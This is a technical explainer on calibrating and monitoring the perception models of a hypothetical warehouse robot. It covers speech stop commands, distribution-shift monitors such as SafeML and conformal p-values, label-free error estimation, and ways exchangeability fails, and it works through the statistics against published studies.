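For the command that restarts a halted robot, engineers should instead limit false acceptances, by calibrating on speech that isn't meant to restart it. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that halts at the word "stop" and resumes at the word "okay". People say "okay" often, and if a colleague's "okay" restarts the arm, someone may still be within reach. A less common phrase or a physical button would be easier to justify.

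### What a trial with three speakers can show

Sangchai and colleagues also tested their speech system, which runs under ROS 2 and sends audio to AssemblyAI's recogniser. Three people each spoke 30 commands. Most of these ended with the word "execute", which the system requires before forwarding them to the planner. The average accuracy was 97.9% (95% confidence interval 91.9% to 100%). They conclude that the emergency words worked reliably in all trials.

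The accuracy figure is the average share of correct words per command, and the results look less impressive when counted by whole commands. The published results list only 29 of the 30 commands. The first two speakers' averages fit if the missing command was fully correct, but the third speaker's average of 95.18% fits only if it scored zero. On this reading, the system transcribed 79 of the 90 spoken commands (88%) without an error and got every word wrong in one that the results don't list. The word counts don't show whether the errors were harmless or affected words such as "left" or "right".

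"Stop" was among the 30 commands, so each of the three speakers said it once in this test, and the system recognised it every time. A system that missed 63% of "stops" would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time, so the result rules out only very high miss rates. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of "stops", Sangchai and colleagues would have needed 299 successes in a row. Those recordings would also have to come from many speakers, because three people saying the word a hundred times each would mostly show how well the system recognises those three voices.

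The result for delay was clearer. With the arm in motion, a spoken "stop" took 1.41 seconds on average to halt it, even though the word bypasses the planning language model. Sangchai and colleagues regard a delay below 1.5 seconds as proof that the design doesn't compromise hardware safety. The warehouse robot would travel another two metres in that time, which is another reason for a local keyword spotter and an emergency button that doesn't depend on speech.

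Small trials with good results are typical of the field. Förster, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, report that speech interfaces on robots fail often in real use, but that the literature mostly reports successes and very rarely documents the failures. Most studies of failure stage it deliberately under controlled conditions. Engineers calibrating a prediction set for "stop" will therefore find few suitable recordings in the literature and will have to collect their own from the people and machines the robot will work beside.

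## Judging reliability from the statistics of images

Labelled examples are slow to collect, while a robot's camera delivers perhaps 30 unlabelled frames every second. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, propose that monitors use such inputs to compute surrogates, meaning measurable quantities that tend to change when a model's performance changes. For the warehouse robot's detector, a surrogate could help with three questions:

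- Is this image unusual? One frame may be nearly black because a pallet blocks the lens.
- Has the stream of images changed? If half the lamps fail, frames are darker on average than last week, although no single frame stands out.
- How often is the detector wrong now? In the darker warehouse it may find 60% of people instead of 95%.

Image statistics can show, without labels, that an image is unusual or that the stream has changed. But the robot's safety depends on the error rate, and inferring that rate from the images can go wrong.

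### Features that describe an image

A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so monitors usually compare a few features computed from them:

| Feature | Calculation | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | Average grey value, from 0 (black) to 255 (white) | Failed lamps, night, overexposure |
| Contrast | Standard deviation of the grey values | Fog, dust, haze |
| Blur | Variance of the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours (low variance means blur) | Poor focus, motion, a greasy lens |
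| Edge density | Share of pixels that an edge-finding program marks as edges | Clutter, a covered lens |
| Internal features | Values that the detector's hidden layers compute from the image | Noise, or textures and shapes the detector rarely met in training |

The simple features are easy to interpret but ambiguous. A plain white wall has as few edges as a blurred image, and camera noise raises the variance of the Laplacian, so a noisy image can be mistaken for a sharp one. Internal features respond to more kinds of change, but an engineer can rarely tell from them what has changed. Retraining the detector also makes their stored values useless.

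In *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) measured how such features relate to missed objects in 505 video frames with 529 birds. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, found 76.7% of the birds against the most cluttered backgrounds, 22.8 percentage points fewer than in its best group. In dark frames it found 84.0%, a drop of 15.4 points. But it did worst at medium sharpness and medium contrast, so a rule that the detector misses more birds in blurrier images would have been wrong here.

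The direction of an effect can also depend on the analysis. RT-DETR performed worst on dark frames, but a regression that accounted for the other features and the recording session linked higher brightness to fewer detections. Arriaga Santana and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causes. They also measured blur inside the true box around each bird. A robot doesn't have that box, so a monitor would have to measure blur over the whole frame or inside the detector's own boxes.

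### SafeML

SafeML is a method for detecting changes in the data that reach a classifier, and also a free software package. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, introduced it. The documentation of SafeML describes five steps:

1. Train a classifier on trusted, labelled data.
2. For each class, store the distributions of the features.
3. In operation, collect incoming samples in a buffer and group them by predicted class.
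4. Compare the distributions in the buffer with the stored ones.
5. Judge the distance against thresholds chosen while designing the system.

If the distance is small, the system carries on. If it is slightly above the threshold, the system can collect more samples first, and if it is far above, another controller or a person takes over.

A monitor for the warehouse robot can store the features of whole frames instead of grouping features by predicted class. Grouping by class doesn't suit an object detector because a frame with a person and two forklifts belongs to two classes, and a person without a bounding box belongs to no group.

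Aslansefat and colleagues also use the distance to estimate the classifier's accuracy, which is a much stronger claim. Their derivation starts from the distance between two classes, which are easier to separate when they are further apart, so errors are rarer. SafeML instead measures the distance between training data and new data, and a larger distance is supposed to mean more errors. The paper supports this link with correlations, not a proof.

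One of its experiments shows how the estimate can fail. In the XOR dataset, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate the classes. A linear classifier's accuracy was 59% on average and 51% in the worst of ten trials, but the estimate based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 77%, and the estimate based on another distance was 99%. The training and validation data came from the same source, so a change in the data did not cause these errors. For the four classifiers that could handle the task, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was within seven points of the lowest accuracy. The other experiments used two more artificial datasets and simulated network traffic, but no images.

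### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

For a feature such as brightness, the empirical distribution function F(x) is the share of images with a value of x or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two such functions:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

F_ref comes from the stored reference images and F_new from the buffer. D is 0 if the two functions are identical and 1 if the two sets of values don't overlap.

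Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,000 reference images and a buffer of 50. Of the reference images, 400 have a mean brightness of 100 or less, so F_ref(100) = 0.40. In the buffer, 32 images are that dark, so F_new(100) = 0.64. If no other brightness value gives a larger gap, D = 0.24.

Some gap would appear by chance even if nothing had changed. For n reference images and m new ones, all independent draws from the same distribution, D exceeds the following critical value in about 5% of cases:

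1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)) = 1.36 × √(1,050 / 50,000) ≈ 0.20

A distance of 0.24 is above this value, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 29 dark images in the buffer instead of 32, the gap at 100 would be 0.18 and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

D does not measure how far the values have moved. If every new image is brighter than every reference image, D is 1 whether the difference is 5 grey levels or 100. The Wasserstein distance, which SafeML also offers, increases with the size of the shift.

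Testing several features raises the false-alarm rate. With five features tested at 5% each, up to 25% of unchanged buffers could trigger at least one alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 1% per feature, which raises the critical value from 0.20 to about 0.24. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tests three colour channels separately at 1% each before passing the verdict to a risk model, so the combined false-alarm rate could reach 3%.

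### Consecutive frames and delayed alarms

The critical value of 0.20 assumes 50 independent images, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, 50 frames cover 1.7 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.5 metres along one aisle. The reference images come from the whole warehouse, so the buffer will often differ from them by more than 0.20 even if nothing has changed.

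A parked robot is the extreme case. If all 50 frames have the same brightness b, F_new jumps from 0 to 1 at b. F_ref is between 0 and 1 at that point, so the gap between F_new and F_ref just before or just after the jump must be at least about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.20, the monitor would raise an alarm every time the robot parked.

The alarm threshold is therefore too low. If 50 frames carry only as much information as 10 independent images, the 5% critical value is above 0.4. Engineers rarely know this equivalent number, but they don't need it if they calibrate on whole stretches of video. For instance, they could record 99 separate stretches of 50 frames during normal work, compute D for each against a fixed reference set, and use the 95th smallest value as the threshold. If a new stretch is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its D exceeds this threshold with a probability of at most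 5%, however similar its frames are to each other.

Even a test with a correct 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if the monitor runs it often. An eight-hour shift contains 17,280 separate 50-frame stretches, so the monitor could raise 864 false alarms. Keeping only one frame every two seconds makes the frames less alike and reduces the number of tests to 288 per shift, with about 14 false alarms, but each 50-frame buffer then takes 100 seconds to fill.

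The delay after a sudden change can be shorter if the buffer drops its oldest frame whenever a new one arrives. If the lights fail and every new frame is darker than all the reference images, ten new frames in a buffer of 50 are enough to raise D to at least 0.20. This takes a third of a second at 30 frames per second, but 20 seconds at one frame every two seconds, in which time the robot can travel 30 metres. A higher threshold, such as 0.6, would require about 30 dark frames.

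A single bad frame changes D by at most 0.02, so a buffer of this size can't detect it. Aslansefat and colleagues had a similar problem with their network data, where a window of 1,500 samples was too long to show a rare type of attack. A shorter window would detect brief events better, but its distances would vary more by chance.

### Choosing the buffer size and the threshold

SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or threshold and leaves both to experts on the application. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for choosing them. It sets the buffer size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. The initial threshold is the distance between the training data and the test samples that the model got wrong.

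Farhad and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, where a classifier used driving data, not camera images, to tell whether a simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous. Power analysis gave a maximum of 91 samples, which they multiplied by 1.3 and rounded to 120. At 30 frames per second, 120 frames take four seconds, in which time the warehouse robot would travel six metres. Standard power analysis also assumes independent samples, so 120 consecutive frames may carry less information than the calculation requires.

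Misclassified samples were farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances were 0.083 and 0.019, respectively. But Farhad and colleagues had first sorted the samples by whether the classifier was right. A robot can't do this during operation, so its buffer contains a mixture of both.

To set the final threshold, they raised the initial one in small steps and compared correct with false alarms. An alarm counted as correct if the classifier got all 120 samples in the batch wrong, and as false if it got 80% right, so an alarm on a batch with half the answers wrong was not counted as either. This produced a suitable threshold for three of the four distances but not for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which Aslansefat and colleagues had judged the most effective overall. For dangerous drivers, the balance between correct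 and false alarms was much worse with every distance.

The results on traffic signs were much clearer. The network classified 99.73% of the signs correctly, which left too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues removed one type of sign from its training data. Accuracy fell to 97.5%. With features from the network's last layer, a suitable threshold separated correct from incorrect classifications completely. However, most of the errors were on the sign the network had never seen. The experiment shows that the monitor can detect an unfamiliar kind of object when the buffer contains little else, but it offers little evidence about mistakes on familiar signs. *Q-SafeML*, an extension of the method to quantum machine learning, still described threshold tuning as a challenge in 2025.

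### A p-value for a single image

A conformal p-value can test one image without a buffer. The engineers choose a nonconformity score that is high for unusual images, such as the difference between an image's brightness and the warehouse average. They compute this score for n ordinary calibration images, which need no boxes or other labels. For a new image with score s_new, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration images with a score of at least s_new) / (n + 1)

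If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, then P(p ≤ α) ≤ α, by the same rank argument that proves coverage. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the monitor flags an image if at most four calibration images score as high or higher, so it flags at most 5% of ordinary images on average.

A given false-alarm level needs at least as many calibration images as the same error level does for coverage. A camera needs a very low level because it produces so many frames. At 30 frames per second, a 5% level permits 5,400 false alarms per hour, and even 0.1% permits 108. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets, and it covers only false alarms. A monitor that used a random number as its score would still meet the guarantee, but it would flag a black frame no more often than a clear one.

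Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, built a monitor from a detector's internal features. The detector, PolyYolo, was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. For 500 training images, they recorded the value of every neuron in one of the last hidden layers, then computed an interval of about two standard deviations around each neuron's mean. An image's score is the share of neurons whose values lie outside their intervals. They did not use separate intervals for each class, because one image can contain many classes and most neurons respond to other parts of the scene.

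The calibration set had 100 images and the alarm level was 5%. This table shows how many of 100 test images the monitor flagged, using either of two layers:

| Test images | Last hidden layer | Layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3 | 6 |
| With mild noise (variance 0.02) | 7 | 9 |
| With stronger noise (0.04) | 91 | 92 |
| With severe noise (0.06) | 100 | 100 |
| With a weak adversarial attack | 65 | 61 |
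| KITTI street scenes | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 street scenes | 100 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate on ordinary images is close to the expected 5%. Hashemi and colleagues leave out the 1 that the conformal p-value formula adds to both the numerator and the denominator, and they don't prove a bound on the false-alarm rate. If their monitor flags a p-value of exactly 5%, the guaranteed upper limit on that rate is just under 6%.

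The most worrying case was mild noise, which Hashemi and colleagues report caused a large drop in detections, although the detector still found large objects. The monitor flagged fewer than one in ten of these images. It may have been too sensitive to KITTI and A2D2, which, like Cityscapes, contain street scenes recorded from cars. It flagged every image from both datasets, but the paper doesn't report how well the detector worked on them. The alarms show that the images differ from Cityscapes, but that difference may not affect the detector.

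### Estimating a detector's error rates without labels

An estimate of the error rate would be more useful to the robot than an alarm about unusual images. The method in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) uses a single unlabelled image to predict how a person detector performs at every confidence threshold under the current conditions. It produces curves for several measures, including recall (the true-positive rate), precision, the number of false alarms per image and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is the number of false boxes at a threshold divided by the number at a threshold of 0.001. This unusual definition is necessary because an image has no fixed number of places where a detector could correctly draw nothing.

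The engineers prepare the monitor in three steps:

1. Take labelled photographs and make copies with 17 kinds of degradation, such as noise, blur, fog and coarse pixels.
2. Run the unchanged detector on all the copies and use the labels to measure its curves under each condition.
3. Train a small network to predict these curves from the detector's internal features. Every image has the curves of its whole condition as the target.

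In operation, the small network needs only the internal features of the current image. Becker and colleagues tested it with YOLOv10-Nano on 1,650 photographs of people, each in 52 versions covering the 17 degradations and the unaltered image. The predicted precision–recall curves had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 when a single average curve was used for every condition. For curves of recall against false-alarm rate, the error was 0.043, compared with 0.108 for the single average curve.

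The curves can help to choose the confidence threshold. The best threshold was about 0.27 for clear images but only about 0.05 for coarsely pixelated ones, because the detector's scores fall when the image is poor. The table compares ways of choosing it by their F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall (their harmonic mean), averaged over the 18 conditions:

| Choice of threshold | F1 | False alarms per image |
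|---|---|---|
| Best value for clear images, used everywhere | 0.641 | 0.15 |
| One value based on the average curves | 0.654 | 0.29 |
| Value predicted for each image | 0.660 | 0.33 |
| Best value for each condition, found with the test labels | 0.662 | 0.32 |

The predicted thresholds come close to the best possible result, but about two thirds of the gain over the first row comes from using one lower threshold everywhere. Predicted thresholds raised overall recall from 51% to 57% and more than doubled the false alarms. This trade-off may suit a robot near people, although it would probably need an even lower threshold, because the F1 score weights precision and recall equally.

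The predicted numbers are less reliable for enforcing a limit. When Becker and colleagues used the curves to try to keep false alarms below 0.1 per image, the detector exceeded that limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After they corrected the predictions with labelled validation images, the detector stayed within the limit in all 18, but they state that this does not guarantee the same result in untested conditions.

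The method also predicts how well the detector works under a given condition, such as a level of noise or blur, not whether it has missed someone in a particular image. One threshold for each condition worked as well as a separate threshold for each image. A predicted recall of 60% therefore means that the detector would find about 60% of the people across many images with similar noise or blur.

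Most of the evidence comes from artificial degradations. The prediction was worse than the average curve for 4 of the 18 conditions. Becker and colleagues also trained monitors on natural driving scenes grouped by setting and time of day. These monitors predicted the curves better than an average did, but the practical gains were small, and the training and test scenes came from the same collection. For the warehouse, engineers would have to label images taken under each kind of lighting and dust they expect, and the estimates would be least reliable in conditions they hadn't foreseen.

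### Unusual images and unreliable detections

The methods support claims of different strength:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| At most 5% of ordinary images have a conformal p-value of 0.05 or less | Guarantee, if they are exchangeable with the calibration images |
| About 5% of unchanged buffers exceed the textbook Kolmogorov–Smirnov value | Guarantee for large samples of independent images, but not for consecutive frames |
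| At most 5% of unchanged stretches exceed a threshold calibrated on recorded stretches | Guarantee, if whole stretches are exchangeable |
| A larger distance from the training data means lower accuracy | Correlation in some experiments |
| The predicted curves match the detector's current recall and false alarms | Measured agreement under the tested conditions |

The guarantees all limit false alarms when nothing has changed, but none limits how many people the detector misses. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a 2021 review, reaches a similar conclusion about monitors that rely on a model's own uncertainty. It finds no theoretically grounded way to choose the uncertainty threshold above which predictions are untrustworthy, and no guarantee that predictions below the threshold are correct.

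Suppose the warehouse owner has the floor repainted. If the floor fills 40% of a typical frame and the new paint is 60 grey levels brighter, the mean brightness rises by 24 levels. Under steady lighting, this could put nearly every frame outside the range of the reference images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would then be close to 1 and the p-values would be tiny. Both monitors would correctly signal a change in the images, but the detector might find people as well as before. The alarms would continue until the engineers updated the reference images, and by then the staff might have learned to ignore the alarms.

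But the engineers can't assume that the new floor is harmless. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) simulated camera faults and measured how well six detectors still found cars. Banding across the picture or 500 dead pixels lowered average precision by at most about four percentage points. Strong blur lowered it from almost 90% to below 60% for every detector. Removing the colours lowered it to below 10% for four of the six, although a person can easily recognise a car in a grey picture. Ceccarelli and Secci note that none of the detectors had been trained on images with altered colours.

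To find out how reliable the detector is on the new floor, the engineers have to label some images of it. If the detector finds 190 people in 200 independent images with one person each, its recall there is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 98%. The engineers can then add the new images to the reference set, and the alarms will stop.

Suppose a worker crouches beside a rack in good light, and the detector draws no box around him. He fills 80 × 100 pixels, or 0.4% of a two-million-pixel frame. Even if he is 50 grey levels darker than the floor behind him, he changes the mean brightness by only 0.2 levels. Contrast, blur and edge density hardly change either. The detector's internal features may also look normal, since a strong response to the worker would probably have produced a box. A buffer of 50 frames doesn't help, because they all look equally ordinary. The method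 of Becker and colleagues might correctly estimate that recall under these conditions is 95%, and this worker would be among the 5% the detector misses.

Misses in ordinary images can outnumber those in unusual images because ordinary images are more common. Suppose 10,000 frames each show one person. In 9,500 ordinary frames, the detector finds 95% of the people and misses 475. In 500 unusual frames, it finds 60% and misses 200. A perfect monitor for unusual images would flag all 500 unusual frames and no others, so it would warn of 200 of the 675 misses, or about 30%. It would also flag 300 frames in which the detector had found the person.

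## Where exchangeability fails on a working robot

The coverage proof requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This is often untrue on a working robot. A frame taken at three in the morning is darker than one taken at noon, and consecutive frames look almost the same. A new worker's voice isn't in the calibration recordings. The effect on coverage depends on how the assumption fails. Sometimes coverage still holds on average, but the robot makes errors for minutes at a time.

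### One threshold for day and night

Suppose that, at a given threshold, the robot's corrected boxes fail to contain 5% of people by day and 30% at night. The engineers calibrate on a pool in which 80% of the images come from the day, so the average error is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

and the robot meets its error level of 0.1. On a night shift every image is a night image and the threshold is the same, so the error is 30%. If the robot passes 1,000 people that night, its boxes fail about 300 of them, where the engineers expected 100.

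The theorem still holds for a moment picked at random from a week with the same mixture of day and night as the calibration data. But it doesn't guarantee coverage within a night shift, because those hours all match only the night part of that data. In winter, when half the working hours are dark, even the weekly average rises to 17.5%.

A changed mix of objects has the same effect. Say the threshold fails for 8% of pallets and 28% of people, and one object in ten in the calibration images is a person. The average error is again 10%. At a loading bay where half the objects are people, it is 18%, although neither people nor pallets look any different. Separate thresholds for each class prevent this, because the error rate within a class doesn't depend on how common the class is. They don't help if the people look different, for instance because they now wear dark winter coats.

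*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested conformal prediction under changes in the mixture of domains, using data from 26 domains with three classes each. The test mixtures were random and mostly concentrated on a few domains. Ordinary conformal prediction reached its coverage target for some mixtures and missed it for others. A threshold set for the worst domain always reached the target but far exceeded it, which made the prediction sets larger than necessary.

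### Ten thousand frames from twenty recordings

The order of video frames carries a lot of information. If a rack hides a worker's legs in one frame, it probably hides them in the next. If a detector's errors were independent and occurred in 10% of frames, it would fail on three consecutive frames once in 1,000 times. In a real video, it could fail on all three close to one time in ten, so a planner can't rely on the next frame to correct an error in the last one.

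Dependence between frames also reduces the effective size of a calibration set. Suppose engineers label 10,000 frames from 20 recordings of 500 frames each and, in the extreme case, all frames in a recording have the same score. The calibration set then contains only 20 different scores. For α = 0.01, the usual formula selects the 9,901st smallest score, which comes from the recording with the highest score. A new recording's score is equally likely to take any of 21 ranks, so it exceeds this threshold with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, instead of the promised 1%.

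At α = 0.1, the threshold is the score of the 19th recording, and average coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%, which meets the 90% target. But the deployed robot's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 independent frames. About 7% of calibration sets would give coverage below 80%.

Frames in real recordings vary, so the truth lies somewhere between 20 examples and 10,000. A rule of thumb from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent frames as

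10,000 / (1 + 499ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same recording. It gives 20 for ρ = 1 and about 200 for ρ = 0.1, so even a weak resemblance removes most of the apparent sample.

This matters when the next frames come from a new recording. If the robot only saw frames from the same 20 recordings, the 10,000 labels would count as nearly 10,000 independent labels. An evaluation that splits the frames at random tests this easier case, because almost every test frame has a near-copy in the calibration set. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* avoids the problem by keeping near-duplicate frames on the same side of each split.

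*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that coverage still holds approximately if the data's statistics stay constant over time and the dependence between distant moments fades, which may be true of a robot that works in one place where conditions don't drift. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a result that puts the loss of coverage on the order of √(t/n), where t is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for frames to become unrelated, and n is the number of frames. If t is 300 frames (ten seconds) and n is 10,000, the possible loss is around 17 percentage points. That is too large to be reassuring, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

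### Calibrating by whole recording or speaker

The remedy is to require that recordings, rather than frames, be exchangeable. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines hierarchical exchangeability by two conditions. Reordering the groups must leave the data's joint distribution unchanged, and so must reordering the examples within a group. The paper's example is a sample of pupils from several classrooms, where the next pupil comes from a new classroom. Video frames violate the second condition, but engineers can restore it by shuffling the frames within each recording. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen frame of a new recording.

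The method changes only how the threshold counts the scores:

1. With K recordings in the calibration set, give each recording a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its frames.
2. Assign the remaining 1/(K+1) to an infinite score, which stands for the new recording.
3. Go up the sorted scores, adding the weights, and stop when the sum reaches 1−α. The score at that point is the threshold.

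With 20 recordings of equal length and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 9,450th smallest of the 10,000 scores. Ordinary calibration would use the 9,001st, so the robot has to accept somewhat larger boxes. At α = 0.01 the threshold is infinite, because the 20 recordings together carry only 95.2% of the total weight, less than the required 99%. The minimum is the same as before, but it now applies to recordings instead of individual scores, so α = 0.01 requires at least 99 recordings.

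The work is therefore more in collecting separate recordings than in labelling frames. Ten labelled frames from each of 99 recordings make 990 labels, about a tenth of the 10,000 above, yet they can support an error level that the 10,000 can't. But someone has to collect the 99 recordings on different days, in different aisles and under different lights.

For speech the groups are speakers, and guaranteeing an error level of 1% for a new worker's "stop" takes at least 99 speakers. With three speakers, as in the trial by Sangchai and colleagues, the lowest level that can be guaranteed for a fourth is 25%. A warehouse with a stable staff can instead record everyone who works there, which is easier. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case where there are a few examples from the new group, such as when a new worker says "stop" several times on the first morning.

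A simpler way to calibrate by group is to draw one frame from each recording and apply ordinary conformal prediction to those frames. This is valid but discards most of the data, and a different draw would give a different threshold. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) averages the p-values from many such draws. The result is more stable, but the proven coverage drops from 1−α to 1−2α, although coverage should be about 1−α in practice, according to the paper.

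Calibrating correctly for each group does not prevent failures from clustering. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) distinguishes coverage across many time series from coverage along a single one, and the ordinary split method provides only the first. A 90% guarantee can therefore hold even if nine recordings are covered throughout and a tenth is not covered at all.

To cover every frame of a run, engineers can calibrate on the worst score from each run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this method in a failure alarm for a two-armed robot. The method smooths the anomaly scores over 50 samples, takes the maximum from each successful run and sets the threshold from those maxima, so that at most a fraction α of normal runs should trigger an alarm. The runs must be similar in length because a longer run has more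 chances to produce a high score. According to the paper, hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or the operator's behaviour still break the guarantee.

### Measured coverage in new light, new places and new voices

If the robot moves to a building unlike any in the calibration set, regrouping the old data does not help. The new scores come from a different distribution, so coverage can rise or fall. In a brighter, tidier building, coverage would probably rise, and the robot's boxes would be larger than necessary.

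*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* has the most relevant measurements for a detector. It uses YOLOv8x with fixed weights and sets a 20% limit on the average loss, which is the share of an image's objects that no detection matches. On BDD100K street scenes, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days. On DAWN, a smaller collection of traffic photographs in bad weather, the detector with one threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits.

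Recalibrating for each condition brought the losses back under 20%. The recalibrated detectors produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in DAWN's four kinds of weather, but between 43 and 117 at night. The guarantee still holds at night, but a warehouse robot with 43 false alarms in every frame could not move, so the detector isn't good enough for use in the dark. Between 11% and 18% of the objects never received a box, even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, so recalibration could not meet a limit of 10%. The robot also has to know which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators in the same experiments failed to identify fog.

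Calibrating in a simulator is even riskier. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained models to estimate a spacecraft's orientation from a single camera image. The task differs from detection, but the synthetic and real images match in distance and pose, so the experiment isolates the effect of appearance. Prediction regions calibrated to 90% coverage on 1,000 synthetic images kept that coverage on other synthetic images. On photographs of a physical mock-up, they covered only 21% to 38% of the rotation errors in diffuse light and 9% to 15% under a harsh lamp. Adjusting the network's internal normalisation to the real images raised coverage under the lamp to only 11% to 20%.

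One might hope that the prediction sets would at least signal the trouble, since an empty set can serve as an alarm. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) provides data on this. It reports a classifier whose thresholds came from clean photographs and whose test images had artificial corruptions at two strengths. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Corruption | Sets with the right class | Empty sets | Non-empty sets without the right class |
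|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, moderate | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Fog, moderate | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Defocus, severe | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Contrast, severe | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Elastic distortion, severe | 26% | 16% | 57% |

Severe loss of contrast mostly produced empty prediction sets, which a monitor can detect. Severe distortion was as harmful as severe defocus, but it gave more than half of all images a set that looked normal and was wrong. A monitor that counts empty sets would therefore miss some kinds of damage.

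Results from outside robotics are similar. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage held on tissue images similar to the calibration images but failed when the domain changed, such as with a move to a different clinic. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the shifted images restored coverage. In *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), the test images came from wildlife cameras in new positions, and prediction sets had to include about 7 of the 182 possible classes to reach 90% coverage.

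No published study appears to report how the coverage of a conformal speech-to-text system changes with a new accent, microphone or noise. The nearest work, *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025), classifies emotions. It varied the share of the data used for calibration from 10% to 90%, and coverage stayed above the 80% target. That tests the effect of the calibration set's size, and gives little evidence about coverage for a worker whose accent is missing from the set. A team that wants to rely on a prediction set for "stop" will have to measure coverage under such changes itself, for instance by leaving one speaker or one microphone out of the calibration set at a time.

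### A robot that decides what it sees

Unlike a detector on a fixed camera, a robot's detector affects which images it receives later, because the planner uses its boxes to decide where the robot goes. Suppose the engineers record the calibration images while a person drives the robot down the middle of each aisle. The finished robot drives close to the racks to save time, so its camera captures people from closer up and more often half hidden.

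The threshold itself can make the robot's data differ from the calibration data. Wider margins make the robot keep a greater distance from people, so they appear smaller in the image and the detector makes different errors. Speech recognition has a similar feedback loop, because after a recognition error, a worker is likely to repeat the command louder and more slowly than anyone spoke in the calibration recordings.

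*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) handles correlation within a run by calibrating on complete runs in which the robot operates under its own control. Its guarantee applies when a new run comes from the same distribution as those runs, with the loop closed in the same way. For the warehouse robot, this means recording calibration data with the final planner and margins in place, then checking that margins recomputed from that data barely differ from those in use. A new planner would require new recordings even if the detector were unchanged.

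### A retrained model with an old threshold

Replacing the model changes the scores even though the warehouse stays the same. The old threshold is a quantile of the old model's scores, and it may fall at a different quantile of the new model's.

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can reduce coverage if the threshold stays the same. The command recogniser described earlier kept every command with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose its successor ranks the right command first more often but spreads its probabilities more evenly. When someone says "stop", it gives "stop" a probability of 0.14 and each of the other eleven commands about 0.08. Its top answer is correct, but no command reaches the threshold, so the prediction set is empty.

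This failure is the easiest to repair. The engineers run the new model on the stored calibration set and compute a new threshold, which requires no new labels. This works as long as nobody used the calibration set for retraining, as they may be tempted to do when labelled data are scarce.

Smaller changes than retraining can have the same effect. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reproduced the sequential method of Andéol and colleagues and found that the published software misplaces YOLOv8's boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. The detector's average precision was 45.1% for single images and 10.7% for batches of eight, with identical weights. In a small test, the boxes had to grow by a factor of 4.70 in batches but only 1.24 for single images. A robot that processes one frame at a time would therefore use the wrong margins if they had been computed in batches.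 This fault probably also explains much of YOLOv8's poor performance against DETR in the original results. For one configuration, the boxes needed a growth factor of 1.30 in the reproduction, whereas Andéol and colleagues had reported 3.87.

### Deliberate interference

Conformal prediction assumes that the next example is drawn at random, so its guarantee does not hold for inputs that an attacker chooses. An attacker can search for an input with an unusually high score, such as a pattern printed on a jacket that stops the detector from finding the wearer. Coverage on such inputs can be zero, and average coverage on past examples does not limit how many of them the robot will meet. Monitors for unusual images offer partial protection at best, since an attacker who knows about them can try to evade them too.

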